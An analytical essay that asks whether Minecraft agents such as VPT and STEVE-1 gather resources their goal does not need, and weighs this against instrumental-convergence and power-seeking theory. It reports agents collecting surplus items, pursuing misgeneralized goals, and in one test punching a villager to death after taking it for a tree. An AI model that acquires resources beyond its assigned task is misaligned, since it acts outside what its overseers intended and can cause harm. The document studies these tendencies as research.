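# Do Minecraft agents gather resources when their goal needs none?

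## Minecraft, its agents, and goals that need no gathering

Minecraft is a sandbox video game in which players explore a world made of cubic blocks, break blocks to collect materials, and use them to build structures or craft tools. It has no required goal. AI researchers have long used it as a test environment and have built programs, called agents, that play it either with a screen, keyboard and mouse, as a person does, or through written code. Some agents accept instructions, such as to chop a tree, look at the sky, find a cave, or build a tower out of blocks they already hold. The last three tasks require no mining or crafting. If an agent mines and crafts anyway, the cause could be a habit copied from human players, a clumsy tool, a misread instruction, or a general tendency to acquire things whatever the goal. A general tendency would interest people who study AI risk because, according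 to a well-known argument in that field, agents with very different goals will tend to acquire resources.

### Survival mode and the crafting chain

Researchers usually run their agents in survival mode, where a player starts with nothing and has to gather or craft every item. In creative mode the game supplies almost any item, so gathering has little point. Survival mode is also dangerous. Falls, hunger and attacks drain the player's health, monsters appear in the dark, and a player who dies drops everything. A day and a night together last twenty minutes of real time, so a player who expects to still be playing after sunset has some reason to collect wood, food and stone, whatever its goal.

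A player starts with wood, hitting a tree for about three seconds to get a log. The crafting recipes are fixed, and *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (2026) lists them in the prompt for its agents: one log makes four planks, four planks make a crafting table, and two planks make four sticks. At the table, three planks and two sticks make a wooden pickaxe, which the player needs to get cobblestone because stone drops nothing when mined by hand. Three cobblestone and two sticks make a stone pickaxe, and eight cobblestone make a furnace. Iron ore drops only when mined with a stone pickaxe or better. The furnace smelts the ore into ingots, with planks or coal as fuel, and three ingots and two sticks make an iron pickaxe. Three logs are enough for the table and the first two pickaxes, with three planks left over.

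*Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind OpenAI's Minecraft model of the same name, reports how quickly proficient players progress through the game. The median player had a crafting table after 50 seconds (about 970 actions, at twenty a second), wooden tools after 1.2 minutes and stone tools after 2.3 minutes. A diamond pickaxe took more than 20 minutes. Some tests of whether agents follow instructions last only two and a half minutes, but a skilled player can make stone tools in that time, so an agent inclined to gather resources would have time to do so.

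### How the agents choose actions

An imitation-trained agent does what a human player would probably do next, and VPT is the standard example. Baker and colleagues paid people to play Minecraft while a recorder logged their keys and mouse. They trained a first model on about 2,000 hours of this play to infer actions from video, then used it to label about 70,000 hours of Minecraft footage from the web. They trained VPT to predict each labelled action from the frames before it. VPT receives the recent screen images, assigns a probability to each combination of keys and mouse movement, and samples one. It takes no goal as input. If people facing a tree often chop it, VPT will often chop it too. Its training videos probably show a lot of tree-chopping, because the researchers found them with search phrases such as "minecraft survival for beginners".

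A reward-trained agent plays many episodes, and an algorithm makes an action more probable when a better score than expected follows it. Baker and colleagues trained VPT further in this way to make a diamond pickaxe, over roughly 1.4 million ten-minute episodes. Since an agent would almost never make one by chance, they also rewarded items along the way: an eighth of a point per log for up to eight logs, one point for a wooden pickaxe, four for an iron one, and 8/3 points for each diamond without limit. Crafting everything on the list takes five logs. The other three rewarded logs were meant as fuel or spares, but the agent rarely collected them. One would still expect such an agent to gather in any world that looks like its training worlds, because it was rewarded for gathering. The training also penalised drift from the original VPT, at least early on, which protected its imitated skills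 and presumably some of its habits.

A language-model agent acts by writing programs or commands. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) connected four copies of a Google DeepMind model to a survival world through Mineflayer, an open-source code library for controlling Minecraft characters. Each copy wrote a short program, such as one to walk to a spot and mine the iron ore nearby, then read the returned text about its position, health and inventory and wrote the next program. After 27 hours and 2,783 programs, the four agents killed the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss.

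In such a system, the model makes the plan, but the tools do much of the gathering. In *EviCraft*, Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that a command such as mineBlock picks its own target and route, using world data that include ores the agent has never seen. When they restricted the tools to what the agent had perceived, three mid-sized models reached a diamond in 32% to 40% of runs, compared with 76% to 94% with the usual access. A count of broken blocks therefore reflects both the model's choices and the tool's. The count is even harder to interpret in hybrid systems such as *MineEvolve* (2026), where a language model plans the steps and an agent descended from VPT presses the keys.

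Agents receive goals in different ways. The training score sets the goal of the reward-trained VPT, and nobody can change it afterwards by asking. A language-model agent gets its goal as text. Faldor and colleagues wrote a single paragraph telling the team to defeat the dragon and that this was the only criterion. Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues (2023) made VPT accept instructions in *STEVE-1* by retraining it with an extra input, a numerical summary of a sixteen-frame video clip. They cut recorded play into stretches of up to ten seconds, labelled each stretch with the clip at its end, and trained the model to predict the player's actions given that label. A second, small model converts a written instruction into the summary of a matching clip. When a user types "look at the sky", STEVE-1 therefore produces the kind of keystrokes that tended to come just before footage of the sky in its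 recordings. A goal can also be a still image. *Attacca* (2026) describes a policy that takes its target from a picture of a different world.

Most of STEVE-1's training recordings came from people OpenAI hired to build houses or make a diamond pickaxe. The rest came from VPT agents playing on their own. The recordings probably contain little footage of a player who only looks at the sky, which may help explain why STEVE-1 sometimes walks off towards a tree.

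### Three kinds of goal

The simplest goals that need no gathering are looking and moving. Lifshitz and colleagues tested STEVE-1 on eleven short instructions. Six tell the agent to dig, break or collect something. The other five are "look at the sky", "go explore", "go swimming", "go underwater" and "open inventory". Each test lasted two and a half minutes, so an agent told to "go explore" covers less distance if it stops to gather wood. In an hour-long test, it would do better with food and torches, and a pickaxe would let it reach more places. Looking at the sky needs no items however long the test lasts, unless the agent has to survive a night.

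Whether a building goal requires gathering depends on the agent's starting inventory, the items it holds when the episode begins. Lifshitz and colleagues list "build a tower" among the instructions STEVE-1 can follow if it already has building blocks, and they attach a similar condition to placing torches or a crafting table. When they prompted STEVE-1 for a tower straight away, it almost never succeeded, but when they had it collect dirt first, it succeeded half the time. Long-horizon tests such as those in *MineEvolve* normally start with an empty inventory, so they can't show whether agents gather when they don't need to. BASALT, a set of tasks described in plain English and scored by human judges, is more helpful.

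An agent meets some goals by stopping, such as staying put, waiting, or stopping once it holds one log. These goals are the most awkward to test in imitation-trained agents. Human players do nothing in 35% of frames. Early versions of VPT did nothing far more often, sometimes in 95% of frames, so Baker and colleagues deleted idle frames from the training data, and Lifshitz and colleagues did the same. An agent trained this way has seen very little standing still, so if it fails to stop, the cause may have nothing to do with resources. Robots show a similar weakness even with no inventory to fill. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) reports that six robot-control models all started to act in every one of their 200 episodes with an empty instruction.

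### What counts as unneeded gathering

Unneeded gathering is mining, collecting or crafting that does not help the agent reach the goal someone has given it. A spare log can help even if the agent never uses it, provided there was a fair chance of needing it. Items can also help indirectly. When Baker and colleagues paid people to build a basic house in ten minutes out of dirt, wood and sand, many spent the first two minutes making a wooden pickaxe and mining stone for tools. The house required no stone, but the stone should count as needed because the tools presumably sped up the rest of the job. A workable standard is to call gathering unneeded if a competent player in the same position, with the same goal and time left, would not expect it to make success more likely, faster or safer.

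Levelling the ground for a house is a goal that needs no gathering. The player digs to make the floor flat, and the dirt they collect is a by-product. If they keep digging after the floor is flat, the extra blocks count as unneeded.

Breaking a misplaced block doesn't count as gathering either, since it corrects a mistake and returns a block the player was holding a moment before. A program that logs every pickup would still record a gain of one, so a fair count has to subtract blocks the agent put down.

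An agent told to look at the sky while standing under a tree has good reason to cut any leaves blocking its view, and it may collect sticks as a result, because leaves sometimes drop them. If the sky was already visible, the cutting is unneeded. The agent may also be wrong about what is in its way. *AgentSpec* (2026) describes a case from Minigrid, a simple grid-based puzzle world, in which a language-model agent has to fetch a purple key but picks up a purple ball because it mistakes the ball for an obstacle. The pickup doesn't help with the task, so it is unneeded by the competent-player standard, but because it was a mistake, it isn't evidence that the agent likes collecting balls.

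Mining after success is the clearest case of gathering that a goal doesn't need, provided the goal has an end, as killing the dragon does and "go explore" does not. It also matters whether the agent is told that it has finished. STEVE-1, for example, keeps receiving the same goal clip until someone changes it. In the run that Faldor and colleagues report, the players stayed active for about a day after the dragon died and ran another 56 programs. The paper is about the win and doesn't describe what those programs did, so the run is not evidence either way.

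Minecraft moves loose items into the inventory of any player who walks over them, so an agent can pick up seeds just by crossing a patch of broken grass. That pickup should not count as gathering, though breaking the grass may count if the agent does it repeatedly and for no purpose. An agent can also break blocks by accident. Baker and colleagues steered a version of VPT with sentences such as "I'm going to chop wood", and found that it collected slightly more dirt than usual when the sentence asked for wood or seeds. They attribute this to how easily a swing at a tree or at grass hits the ground. They were testing whether the sentences had any effect and mentioned the dirt only in passing, but it suggests that item counts can include things the agent wasn't trying to collect. Lifshitz and colleagues scored several of their tests by the largest number of logs, seeds or dirt blocks in the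 inventory during an episode. This score measures how many items the agent held, so other evidence is needed to explain why it had them.

### An act and a tendency

A standing acquisitive tendency is a disposition to gather whatever the goal, even when gathering is useless or hinders the agent. A single video can show an agent gathering resources it doesn't need, but a tendency can only be inferred from many episodes with different goals. An agent that chops wood when it should be looking at the sky may have failed to carry out the task, misinterpreted the instruction or reverted to VPT's usual behavior. The evidence for a tendency would be much stronger if the same agent also gathered when its task was to swim or to build from a full inventory, and continued even when gathering hindered it.

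The distinction matters because of the instrumental convergence thesis. Most later writers start from the version in Bostrom (2012), *The Superintelligent Will*, which says that some intermediate aims would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Acquiring resources and staying in existence are two such aims. An agent that makes paperclips and an agent that calculates digits of pi could both use more energy and more computers, and the fear is that a very capable agent would take them at people's expense. Others have since tried to prove formal versions of the thesis for power in general. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the thesis conflates the claim that certain things would help with many goals with the claim that many agents will pursue those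 things. For example, Thorstad does not rob banks, even though money would help with many of Thorstad's goals.

An agent that gathered wood when told to look at the sky would not confirm Bostrom's thesis, at least not directly. The thesis is about gathering resources as a means to an end, and an agent has no instrumental reason to gather resources that don't serve its end. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that resources have instrumental value for some objectives in some environments, and that a given resource may be irrelevant or too hard to obtain. Stephen Omohundro, who wrote on the subject before Bostrom, used the term "basic drives" for tendencies that an advanced system will have unless something counteracts them. Bostrom thought the word "drives" was misleading, because most people have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have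 a drive to do it.

An agent that gathers resources only as a means to its goal should stop when gathering doesn't help. Its designers could then limit gathering by choosing goals that need few resources, or by making resources harder to get. If the agent instead has a standing tendency to gather, whatever its origin, changing the goal would not change the behaviour, and the agent might cause harm even when its instruction is harmless. Anyone worried about instrumental convergence therefore needs to know which kind of agent they have, and they can't find out by counting how much wood it collects under a single instruction.

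## What theory predicts when resources are useless to the goal

Bostrom's thesis is about gathering resources as a means to an end, so on a strict reading it predicts no gathering when the goal needs no materials. Chopping a tree even slightly hinders an agent told to look at the sky, because the agent has to face the trunk while it chops. An agent that knew its goal, understood the game and always chose the action that best served the goal would not chop the tree.

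Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* argues that an agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible would be irrational to hoard resources on the way, because that would delay the milk. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) makes a similar point about survival. A robot needs to survive to fetch coffee, but only until the errand is done. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann are more concerned about agents whose goals cover long periods and many situations, because resources stay useful to those agents. Most Minecraft instructions are more like the coffee errand, so an agent that doesn't gather resources under them is little evidence that agents with larger goals won't.

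Instrumental reasoning doesn't predict whether an agent will gather resources when doing so neither helps nor hinders its goal. For example, an agent that has finished its task and has nothing else to do neither gains nor loses anything by chopping a tree.

### A theorem about most goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a formal version of instrumental convergence. They model the world as a Markov decision process, with a finite set of states, a set of actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A reward function gives every state a number. A discount rate, γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks each reward more the more steps away it is. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns the largest possible total discounted reward.

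The power of a state is, roughly, how well an agent starting there could do on average, across many different reward functions:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [best achievable total from s − reward at s]

The subtraction removes the reward for starting in s, and the fraction stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. If the agent can either stay or move to a second state and stay there, the power is 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

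Now imagine a player at a fork in a path who can't turn back after choosing. The left branch goes up to a hilltop with a view of the sky. The right branch goes down to a valley, where the player can settle in a forest or in a cave. The three places are worth 3, 2 and 1 points, in an order we don't know. The best place is in the valley in four of the six possible orders, so going right is optimal for most of these reward functions. It also gives the player more power. Turner and colleagues prove this in general. If the futures open after one action include a copy of the futures open after another, and the agent can't reach either set in some other way, the first action is optimal for at least as many ways of reshuffling the rewards among the states as the second.

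If we then learn that only the hilltop scores, the player should go left. The theorem is still true, but the reshuffled reward functions that favour the valley are goals this player doesn't have. Turner and colleagues point out that their results apply to individual reward functions as well as to probability distributions over them. But the result for an individual function counts its reshuffled versions, so it doesn't cover the case of one known goal. When the rewards change places, "look at the sky" becomes "hold a log" or "stand in a cave", and most of those goals could favour gathering even though the original does not.

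The theorem is also only loosely linked to gathering. Turner and colleagues prove that optimal agents tend to keep their options open. At the end, they conjecture that such agents also tend to accumulate resources if they care about distant rewards almost as much as near ones. One of their smaller results suggests that easily available resources add little power. If an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, and rewards run from 0 to 1, the power of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.001 when γ is 0.999. Getting a log takes more than one step, but a player beside a forest can get one whenever it likes, so already having one shouldn't make much difference to its power.

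Seeking power can also be a detour. Turner and colleagues describe a small environment where one action gives access to three final states and another leads more directly to two of them. With random rewards, the first action leads to more power (3/4 against 2/3), but it is optimal only a third of the time, when the state that only it can reach has the highest reward. Making a full set of tools before setting out is often such a detour.

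The proofs assume an optimal agent that can observe the whole state of its world, but Minecraft agents usually see one screen at a time and play far from optimally. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) extends the results to many other decision procedures. These extended results also describe tendencies across many possible settings of the agent, so they don't predict what an agent with a single known goal will do.

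### Objections to the step from useful to pursued

Like Thorstad, Gallow separates what would help an agent from what it will pursue, and emphasizes what the agent would have to give up to pursue it. A billion dollars would help Gallow with many things, but Gallow is unlikely to try to become a billionaire because of the time it would take and the chance of failure. A log is much easier to get, but we still have to compare what the agent gives up for the log with what the log could do for it.

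Gallow then asks what we could predict about a rational agent if we knew nothing about its desires and treated them as a random draw. Given any two actions with different expected consequences, the agent is as likely to prefer one as the other. With more options or a series of decisions, some biases appear, including one towards actions that allow more choices later. Suppose a game offers a different prize each day for twenty days and ends when the player takes one. The first prize has only a one in twenty chance of being the player's favourite, so a player with unknown tastes will probably wait. Collecting a log is a bit like waiting because it makes more recipes available, so we might expect some gathering from an agent whose desires are unknown. But the bias is towards having later choices, not towards resources or safety as such, and Gallow notes that it would also draw an agent into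 repeated Russian roulette if surviving each round brought another choice. If we know that the player wants the first prize, we should expect the player to take it.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) is more sympathetic to instrumental convergence. Tarsney also represents ignorance of an agent's goals by generating them at random, and shows that power, under several definitions, is useful for most of them. However, no such definition can rank every pair of options an agent might face, and in the unranked cases we can't predict its choice without knowing something about its goals. Tarsney thinks the thesis is more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, and gathering logs in Minecraft does not give an agent that chance.

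Thorstad objects to the counting itself, because an agent maximises its own values, and how it would act under reshuffled values tells us little about what it will do. One could answer that the agent's values might easily have come out differently, so the count shows how unlikely we are to get an agent that leaves resources alone. Thorstad replies that this likelihood depends on how training shapes values, which Turner and colleagues do not model.

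The count also depends on how the world is divided into states. Thorstad imagines replacing an agent's single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move around in but never leave. By the theorem, most reward functions would then favour going there. Similarly, if each direction in which a player on the hilltop could gaze at the sky counts as a separate place to settle, the hilltop has far more places than the valley, and most reward functions favour the hilltop.

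I would not dismiss the argument about luck entirely, and neither should anyone running these tests.

 The experimenter knows the instruction but can't be sure what goal, if any, training has produced in the agent.

### Habit and misunderstanding

The prediction that an agent won't gather useless resources assumes that its goal is the one in the instruction, that it understands its situation, that gathering has some downside for it, and that it chooses actions for their consequences. If an agent gathers anyway, at least one of these assumptions is false. This could plausibly happen in six ways, which would lead to different patterns of behaviour.

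An imitation-trained agent may gather resources because people do. If the instruction only slightly changes the probabilities that the agent assigns to its actions, the agent will still often chop a tree in front of it. In that case, it should gather the same materials in roughly the same order as it does without any instruction. It should gather less when researchers strengthen the instruction or retrain it on recordings of people who only look around. A full inventory should make little difference, unless the players it learned from stopped gathering when they had plenty.

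The agent may also misread the instruction or the scene. Ngo and colleagues distinguish capability misgeneralization, in which an agent acts incompetently in an unfamiliar situation, from goal misgeneralization, in which it competently pursues the wrong goal. Misreading is a failure of competence, so it belongs to the first category. It should depend heavily on wording, so that an agent digs when asked for a "tower" but not when asked for the same structure in other words. It should also cause mistakes in both directions. An agent that sometimes chops wood when it should look at the sky should sometimes do the reverse. If nearly all of its mistakes involve extra gathering, misreading is a poor explanation.

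### Later goals and spare time

Gathering can make sense for an agent that doesn't know what it will have to do next. Turner's thesis includes a formal game in which a human tells an AI its objective only after a delay. Until then, the AI does best by maximising its expected performance over a range of plausible objectives. In Minecraft, wood would be useful for many such objectives.

Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain*, trained an agent in conditions where stored items could be useful in this way. They studied the best order for teaching tasks and did not measure unneeded gathering. Their agent had five minutes to obtain a target item. After each success or failure, it received a new target in the same world and kept its items. An episode lasted up to thirty minutes but ended early after two failures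 in a row. Even then, the agent had a 50% chance of starting the next episode with its old inventory.

Gathering resources early doesn't always help, even with more goals to come. If a log takes three seconds to get now and would take three seconds later, fetching it early only delays the current goal. Gathering early helps if wood is closer now than it will be later, for instance because the agent is about to go underground, or if the next goal has a tight deadline. An agent that gathers to prepare for later goals should prefer materials with many uses, gather more when its instruction is vague, and stop when it learns that the current goal is the last. It also needs some way of knowing that other goals may follow. A language model can get this information from its prompt, and a reward-trained agent can learn it from episodes like those of Kanitscheider and colleagues.

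A simpler explanation is that the agent has spare time. Once it has built its tower, for example, gathering no longer interferes with its goal, and it may fall back on whatever it usually does. If so, it should start gathering only after completing the goal, and gathering should not lower its success rate. An agent whose goal takes work until the end, such as keeping the sky in view, should not gather at all.

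### A "gather first" routine

If most of an agent's training goals start with collecting wood, the agent may learn to collect wood first and act on the particular goal afterwards. This would waste time on the few goals that need no wood, but training might not correct it. The less reward the agent loses by wasting that time, the less training discourages the habit.

Suppose that nine goals in ten need wood and one does not. The agent earns one point for reaching its goal, and each step of delay multiplies that point by 0.999, the discount that Kanitscheider and colleagues used. A detour of n steps then reduces the reward by a fraction 1 − 0.999ⁿ on goals that need no wood, and by a tenth of that on average over all goals. At VPT's rate of twenty actions a second, collecting one log takes about 60 steps, and the median proficient player took about 970 steps to make a crafting table. The agent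 that Kanitscheider and colleagues trained chose about five actions a second, so the same detours would take it fewer steps.

| Detour | Actions per second | Steps | Loss on goals that need no wood | Average loss over all goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One log | 20 | 60 | 6% | 0.6% |
| Crafting table | 20 | 970 | 62% | 6% |
| One log | 5 | 15 | 1.5% | 0.15% |
| Crafting table | 5 | 243 | 22% | 2% |

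An average loss of 0.6% is hard to detect among the ordinary differences between episodes, such as how far away the nearest tree is. An agent that can tell its goals apart would gain more by dropping the habit, recovering the full 6% on goals that need no wood, but it gets those goals only a tenth of the time. A long detour lowers the score about ten times as much as a short one, so training should remove it sooner. Any routine that survives should therefore be short, perhaps a log or two, and come at the start of the episode whatever the goal. It should weaken if researchers add more training goals that need no wood or penalize delay more heavily. Pure imitation training doesn't discourage the routine in this way, because it has no score for the wasted seconds to reduce.

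Kanitscheider and colleagues' agent had even less reason to drop such a routine. All 107 of its goals were to obtain an item, from dirt to diamond equipment. Some needed no wood, but none was to look at something, travel somewhere or stay put. Only the discount, the time limits and any danger along the way penalized extra gathering. The agent could only be given goals from a fixed list of items, so nobody could test it on a goal like looking at the sky.

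### Gathering for its own sake

Finally, an agent may come to value gathering in itself. Ngo and colleagues argue that training tends to produce goals that consistently correlate with reward. Many real-world tasks require resources, so training could keep reinforcing acquiring them until it becomes a goal of its own. They compare this to humans evolving to want social approval, which correlated with reproductive success among our ancestors. Turner's thesis describes a similar possibility, in which an agent's learned objective prioritizes staying alive and gaining resources because both improved its performance in training. Turner offers this as part of an "implausibly specific" scenario meant to illustrate the problem.

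On this account, instrumental convergence causes the gathering indirectly, through training. Resources are useful for many training goals, so gathering them earns reward, and the agent keeps gathering them even when they are useless to its goal. The strict prediction fails because the gathering is no longer instrumental in that case.

Designers can also reward gathering directly. In four of their five training variants, Kanitscheider and colleagues gave the agent a bonus for collecting items, whether or not the items were relevant to its current goal, because it rarely obtained difficult items by chance. Without the bonus the agent learned to obtain only 17 of the 107 items, and with it 43. But the researchers noted that the bonus could distract the agent, since collecting easy items might earn more reward than attempting a hard goal. When they limited the bonus to items the agent could not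 yet reliably obtain, it learned to obtain about 70. Choosing training goals according to the agent's progress raised the number to 82. The bonus halved with each further copy of an item, so it rewarded collecting a variety of items more than hoarding one.

Ngo and colleagues expect training on a wider range of tasks to remove many accidental correlations with reward, though some could survive. Thorstad is more optimistic and argues that such errors become rarer as systems grow more capable and train in more varied environments. The known examples mostly involve very simple agents, such as one that collected more keys than it had chests to open. For gathering, however, the number of tasks matters less than whether gathering is useless in any of them. Kanitscheider and colleagues' 107 goals were varied for their time, but all of them rewarded getting something.

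A fixed routine and a learned goal can produce the same behavior for the first minute, but their effects should differ when circumstances change. If researchers remove the trees and put logs in a chest, an agent with a chopping routine may wander or hit the wrong blocks, while a capable agent that values wood should open the chest. The routine should also end after its usual few logs, whereas an agent that values wood should keep gathering even when this makes it fail its assigned task.

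## What agents do without a goal, and how an instruction changes it

VPT takes no goal as input, so its free play shows what an imitation-trained agent does without one. STEVE-1 is the same kind of model, but it also takes an instruction. If STEVE-1 chops wood when told to look at the sky, it may be doing what it would have done without the instruction.

### VPT's free play

Baker and colleagues found about 270,000 hours of Minecraft video with searches aimed at beginners, such as "minecraft survival fresh start" and "let's play minecraft episode 1". These searches tend to find the start of a game, when a player owns nothing and needs wood. The researchers discarded videos with words such as "timelapse" or "multiplayer" in the title or description. They then paid workers to label whether each of 8,800 sample images came from survival mode, which displays health and hunger bars that creative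 mode lacks. A classifier trained on those images cut the collection to about 70,000 hours. The researchers wanted videos that matched their test worlds, but the filter also removed most footage of people building with blocks they hadn't had to gather.

They then ran VPT in new survival worlds for 2,500 episodes of 60 minutes each. It chopped trees, turned the logs into planks and made some sticks. It also picked flowers, made dyes from them, hunted animals, ate berries and mushrooms, and took items from chests in villages. Besides gathering, it swam, crossed rough ground, and climbed by jumping and placing blocks under itself. Baker and colleagues counted items to measure the model's skill and did not ask whether VPT had any use for them.

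VPT made 0.19 crafting tables per episode, or about one every five hours, while the paid players made 5.44 an hour. The gap probably reflects a lack of skill more than a lack of inclination. Making a table takes a precise series of mouse movements in a menu, whereas chopping a tree mostly means holding down a button. Smaller models made tables only when the researchers trained them on more than 5,000 hours of video. At its measured rate, VPT would make a table in about one of every 125 tests lasting two and a half minutes, so logs and dirt are better measures of its default behaviour in short tests.

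This default needs no goal of the model's own. An imitation model sees the screen but not what the recorded player was trying to do, so it has to average over the aims that players tend to have in such a scene:

probability of an action = sum over possible aims of (probability of the aim × probability of the action given that aim)

Suppose 100 recorded players each stand by a tree with an empty inventory. Ninety of them want wood and attack the tree nine times in ten. The other ten want something else and attack it one time in ten. A perfect imitator of these players would attack with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. It would do so in any world where it starts next to a tree with an empty inventory, as it does in most tests.

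### How easily the default moves

Baker and colleagues changed what VPT does by default by training it further on 420 hours of recordings in which people had ten minutes to build a basic house. When it played freely again, it made 213 times as many crafting tables as before and 59 times as many planks, and collected 7 times as many logs. It also mined cobblestone and made wooden and stone tools, none of which the original model had managed. Many of the people in the recordings began by making tools, and the model had learned to make the same preparations even when no one had asked it for a house.

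Training VPT on a larger set of recordings, about 3,000 hours of online video showing the first five minutes of new games, had less effect. The resulting agent made 2.5 times as many crafting tables and collected 4.3 times as many logs as the original, but it showed no new behaviors.

Some of the extra crafting may have been more than even house-building required. If the factor of 213 applies to the rate of 0.19, the retrained model made about 40 tables an hour, seven times as many as the paid players. A builder rarely needs more than a few. Baker and colleagues rightly present the increase as a gain in ability, and the two figures may not share a baseline, so this is only weak evidence of a surplus.

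The house recordings contained only 0.6% as much footage as VPT's original training data, but they changed its behavior a great deal. A similar amount of footage of people sightseeing would probably weaken its tendency to gather resources, and this would be fairly easy to test.

STEVE-1 starts from a version of VPT that Baker and colleagues had trained with rewards for the items leading to a diamond pickaxe, in addition to imitation. Lifshitz and colleagues tried several starting points and got the best results from this one, which was better at crafting and chopping down trees. The default behavior STEVE-1 inherited therefore came partly from copying people and partly from being rewarded for logs.

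Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) studied how a closely related reward-trained VPT makes decisions in *Interpretability in Action*. At the start of an episode, it walks to the nearest tree and chops four logs. When a tree is right in front of it, its probability of attacking is often above 99.99%. Its memory covers only about six seconds, so it can't be following a long plan made at the start. Jucys and colleagues suggest that it identifies its current stage from the last few frames and a handful of earlier ones, such as the moment when a block broke.

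Jucys and colleagues also gave the agent enough logs for a crafting table at the start of an episode. On the first try, it opened its inventory, picked up the logs, dropped them and went off to chop trees. They needed more than 500 further episodes to see this again, and they call such observations anecdotes. In most of the other episodes, the agent skipped the chopping, crafted with the logs it had and got on with its task. This common result is more informative than the rare one, but the task did need wood, so the results don't show what the agent would do under a goal that needed none.

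In another test, the researchers placed a villager in brown clothes under some leaves and kept it from moving. The agent punched the villager to death in roughly 30% of episodes. They describe this as goal misgeneralization, but it could equally be a perception error, since the agent seems to have mistaken the villager for a tree trunk. Either way, something that looks like a tree is enough to start the agent chopping, even if there is no wood to collect.

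### How STEVE-1's training goals are made

STEVE-1 learned its goals from short stretches of recorded play, each labelled with the clip at its end. This method, called hindsight relabelling, treats whatever a player ended up doing as what the player was trying to do. Each stretch lasts a random number of steps between 15 and 200, so no goal is more than ten seconds away.

The recordings came to 54 million frames, or about 750 hours. In the VPT agents' share, a program added variety by randomly switching between versions of VPT and sometimes turning the agent to face a new direction. Paid players supplied nearly three quarters of the footage, split equally between building a house from scratch, building a house from random starting materials, and trying to make a diamond pickaxe. About a quarter of the footage therefore came from players who began with materials in hand, so STEVE-1 was trained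 on some building that needed less gathering, but on far less play that had no use for materials at all.

With the ten-second limit, no training goal is far enough ahead to need much preparation. If a player digs dirt for a minute and then stacks it into a tower, the program labels most of the digging with clips of digging and most of the stacking with clips of stacking. STEVE-1 learns both skills, but its training data rarely labels digging with the goal of a tower. This is probably why it almost never built a tower when asked for one with nothing in its inventory. Lifshitz and colleagues tried longer limits of 300 and 400 steps, but performance fell, apparently because actions that long before a clip have less to do with it.

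*GROOT* (2023), which introduces an agent that follows whole gameplay videos, makes the related criticism that a goal showing only an outcome leaves out the detailed procedural information that building tasks require. In one apparent exception, STEVE-1, with enough training, sometimes collected logs and then built a small tower when given only a clip of tower-building. Lifshitz and colleagues think this happened because the tower in the clip was made of logs. If they are right, the agent was imitating what it saw rather than working out that it needed materials.

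So if STEVE-1 gathers wood under an instruction that needs none, it is probably not stocking up for later. This stage of its training did not teach it to prepare more than ten seconds ahead, although in the earlier reward training it received rewards for early items that led to later ones.

Random labelling can also attach gathering to goals that don't need it. A player chopping a tree often looks up to reach the higher logs, and may then see the sky through the leaves. If the program picks that moment, the chopping becomes an example of how to get a view of the sky. I haven't seen a count of how often this happens in STEVE-1's data, but the training recordings include a lot of tree-chopping.

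Lifshitz and colleagues chose random moments because the method was simple and covered a wide range of goals, and they suggest that later work could choose more meaningful ones. Park, Cho and Ahn (2025) did so in *CrafterDojo*, which rebuilds VPT and STEVE-1 for Crafter, a simple two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. A Crafter player can place a table, make a wooden pickaxe and make a wooden sword in three steps, so a randomly chosen goal could combine all three. Park and colleagues cut the recordings at each recognisable event and chose goals only from within each piece. They aimed to improve performance and did not measure unneeded gathering, but the same change in Minecraft should remove some accidental links between chopping and the sky.

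### Why standing still is hard to learn

Removing idle frames, in which the player presses no key and does not move the mouse, affects "look at the sky" more than almost any other instruction. The best way to follow that instruction is to tilt the view upwards and then do nothing. If a recorded player did this, the filter would keep the second or so of tilting and delete the idle frames after it, so the tilt would be followed directly by whatever the player did next.

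Baker and colleagues compared deleting every idle frame with deleting only runs of at least 3 or at least 21 idle frames, and found that filtering generally increased crafting. Deleting runs of at least 3 worked slightly better than the other options, but they discovered this after training their largest models with every idle frame removed.

An agent can learn to wait if its training data includes some waiting. About half the frames in Park and colleagues' Crafter recordings were idle. They found that deleting all the idle frames made the agent worse at useful waiting, such as sheltering from monsters, so they kept idle runs of 20 steps or more unless the player was asleep. After this filtering, 3% of the remaining frames were idle.

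STEVE-1 was trained on recordings with the long pauses removed, so when it is told to "look at the sky", we should expect it to keep doing something after it has found the sky. What it does will depend on the scene. Beside a tree, the most common next action in the recordings is probably chopping. A useful comparison would be an agent trained on the same recordings with the long pauses left in. If that agent chopped less under the same instruction, much of STEVE-1's chopping would come from never having learned to stop.

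Another adjustment pushed STEVE-1 towards breaking blocks. Lifshitz and colleagues noticed that when a goal clip showed a player hitting a block without breaking it, the agent avoided breaking blocks. Many of the clips their software had matched to written instructions had this problem, so they moved each of those clips eight frames later to make it more likely to show the block breaking. The change helped with instructions such as "chop a tree", and there is no reason to think it was meant to affect the others. It shows how closely the agent's behaviour follows small details of the goal clip.

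### Strengthening an instruction

An agent that is given a goal may not act on it. Baker and colleagues trained a version of VPT on video captions, then opened a crafting menu, gave the agent materials and told it what to make. If it had the materials for a stone pickaxe and they asked for a wooden one, it often made the stone one. The instruction had no significant effect on what the agent crafted, and it seemed to choose whatever a human player would usually make next.

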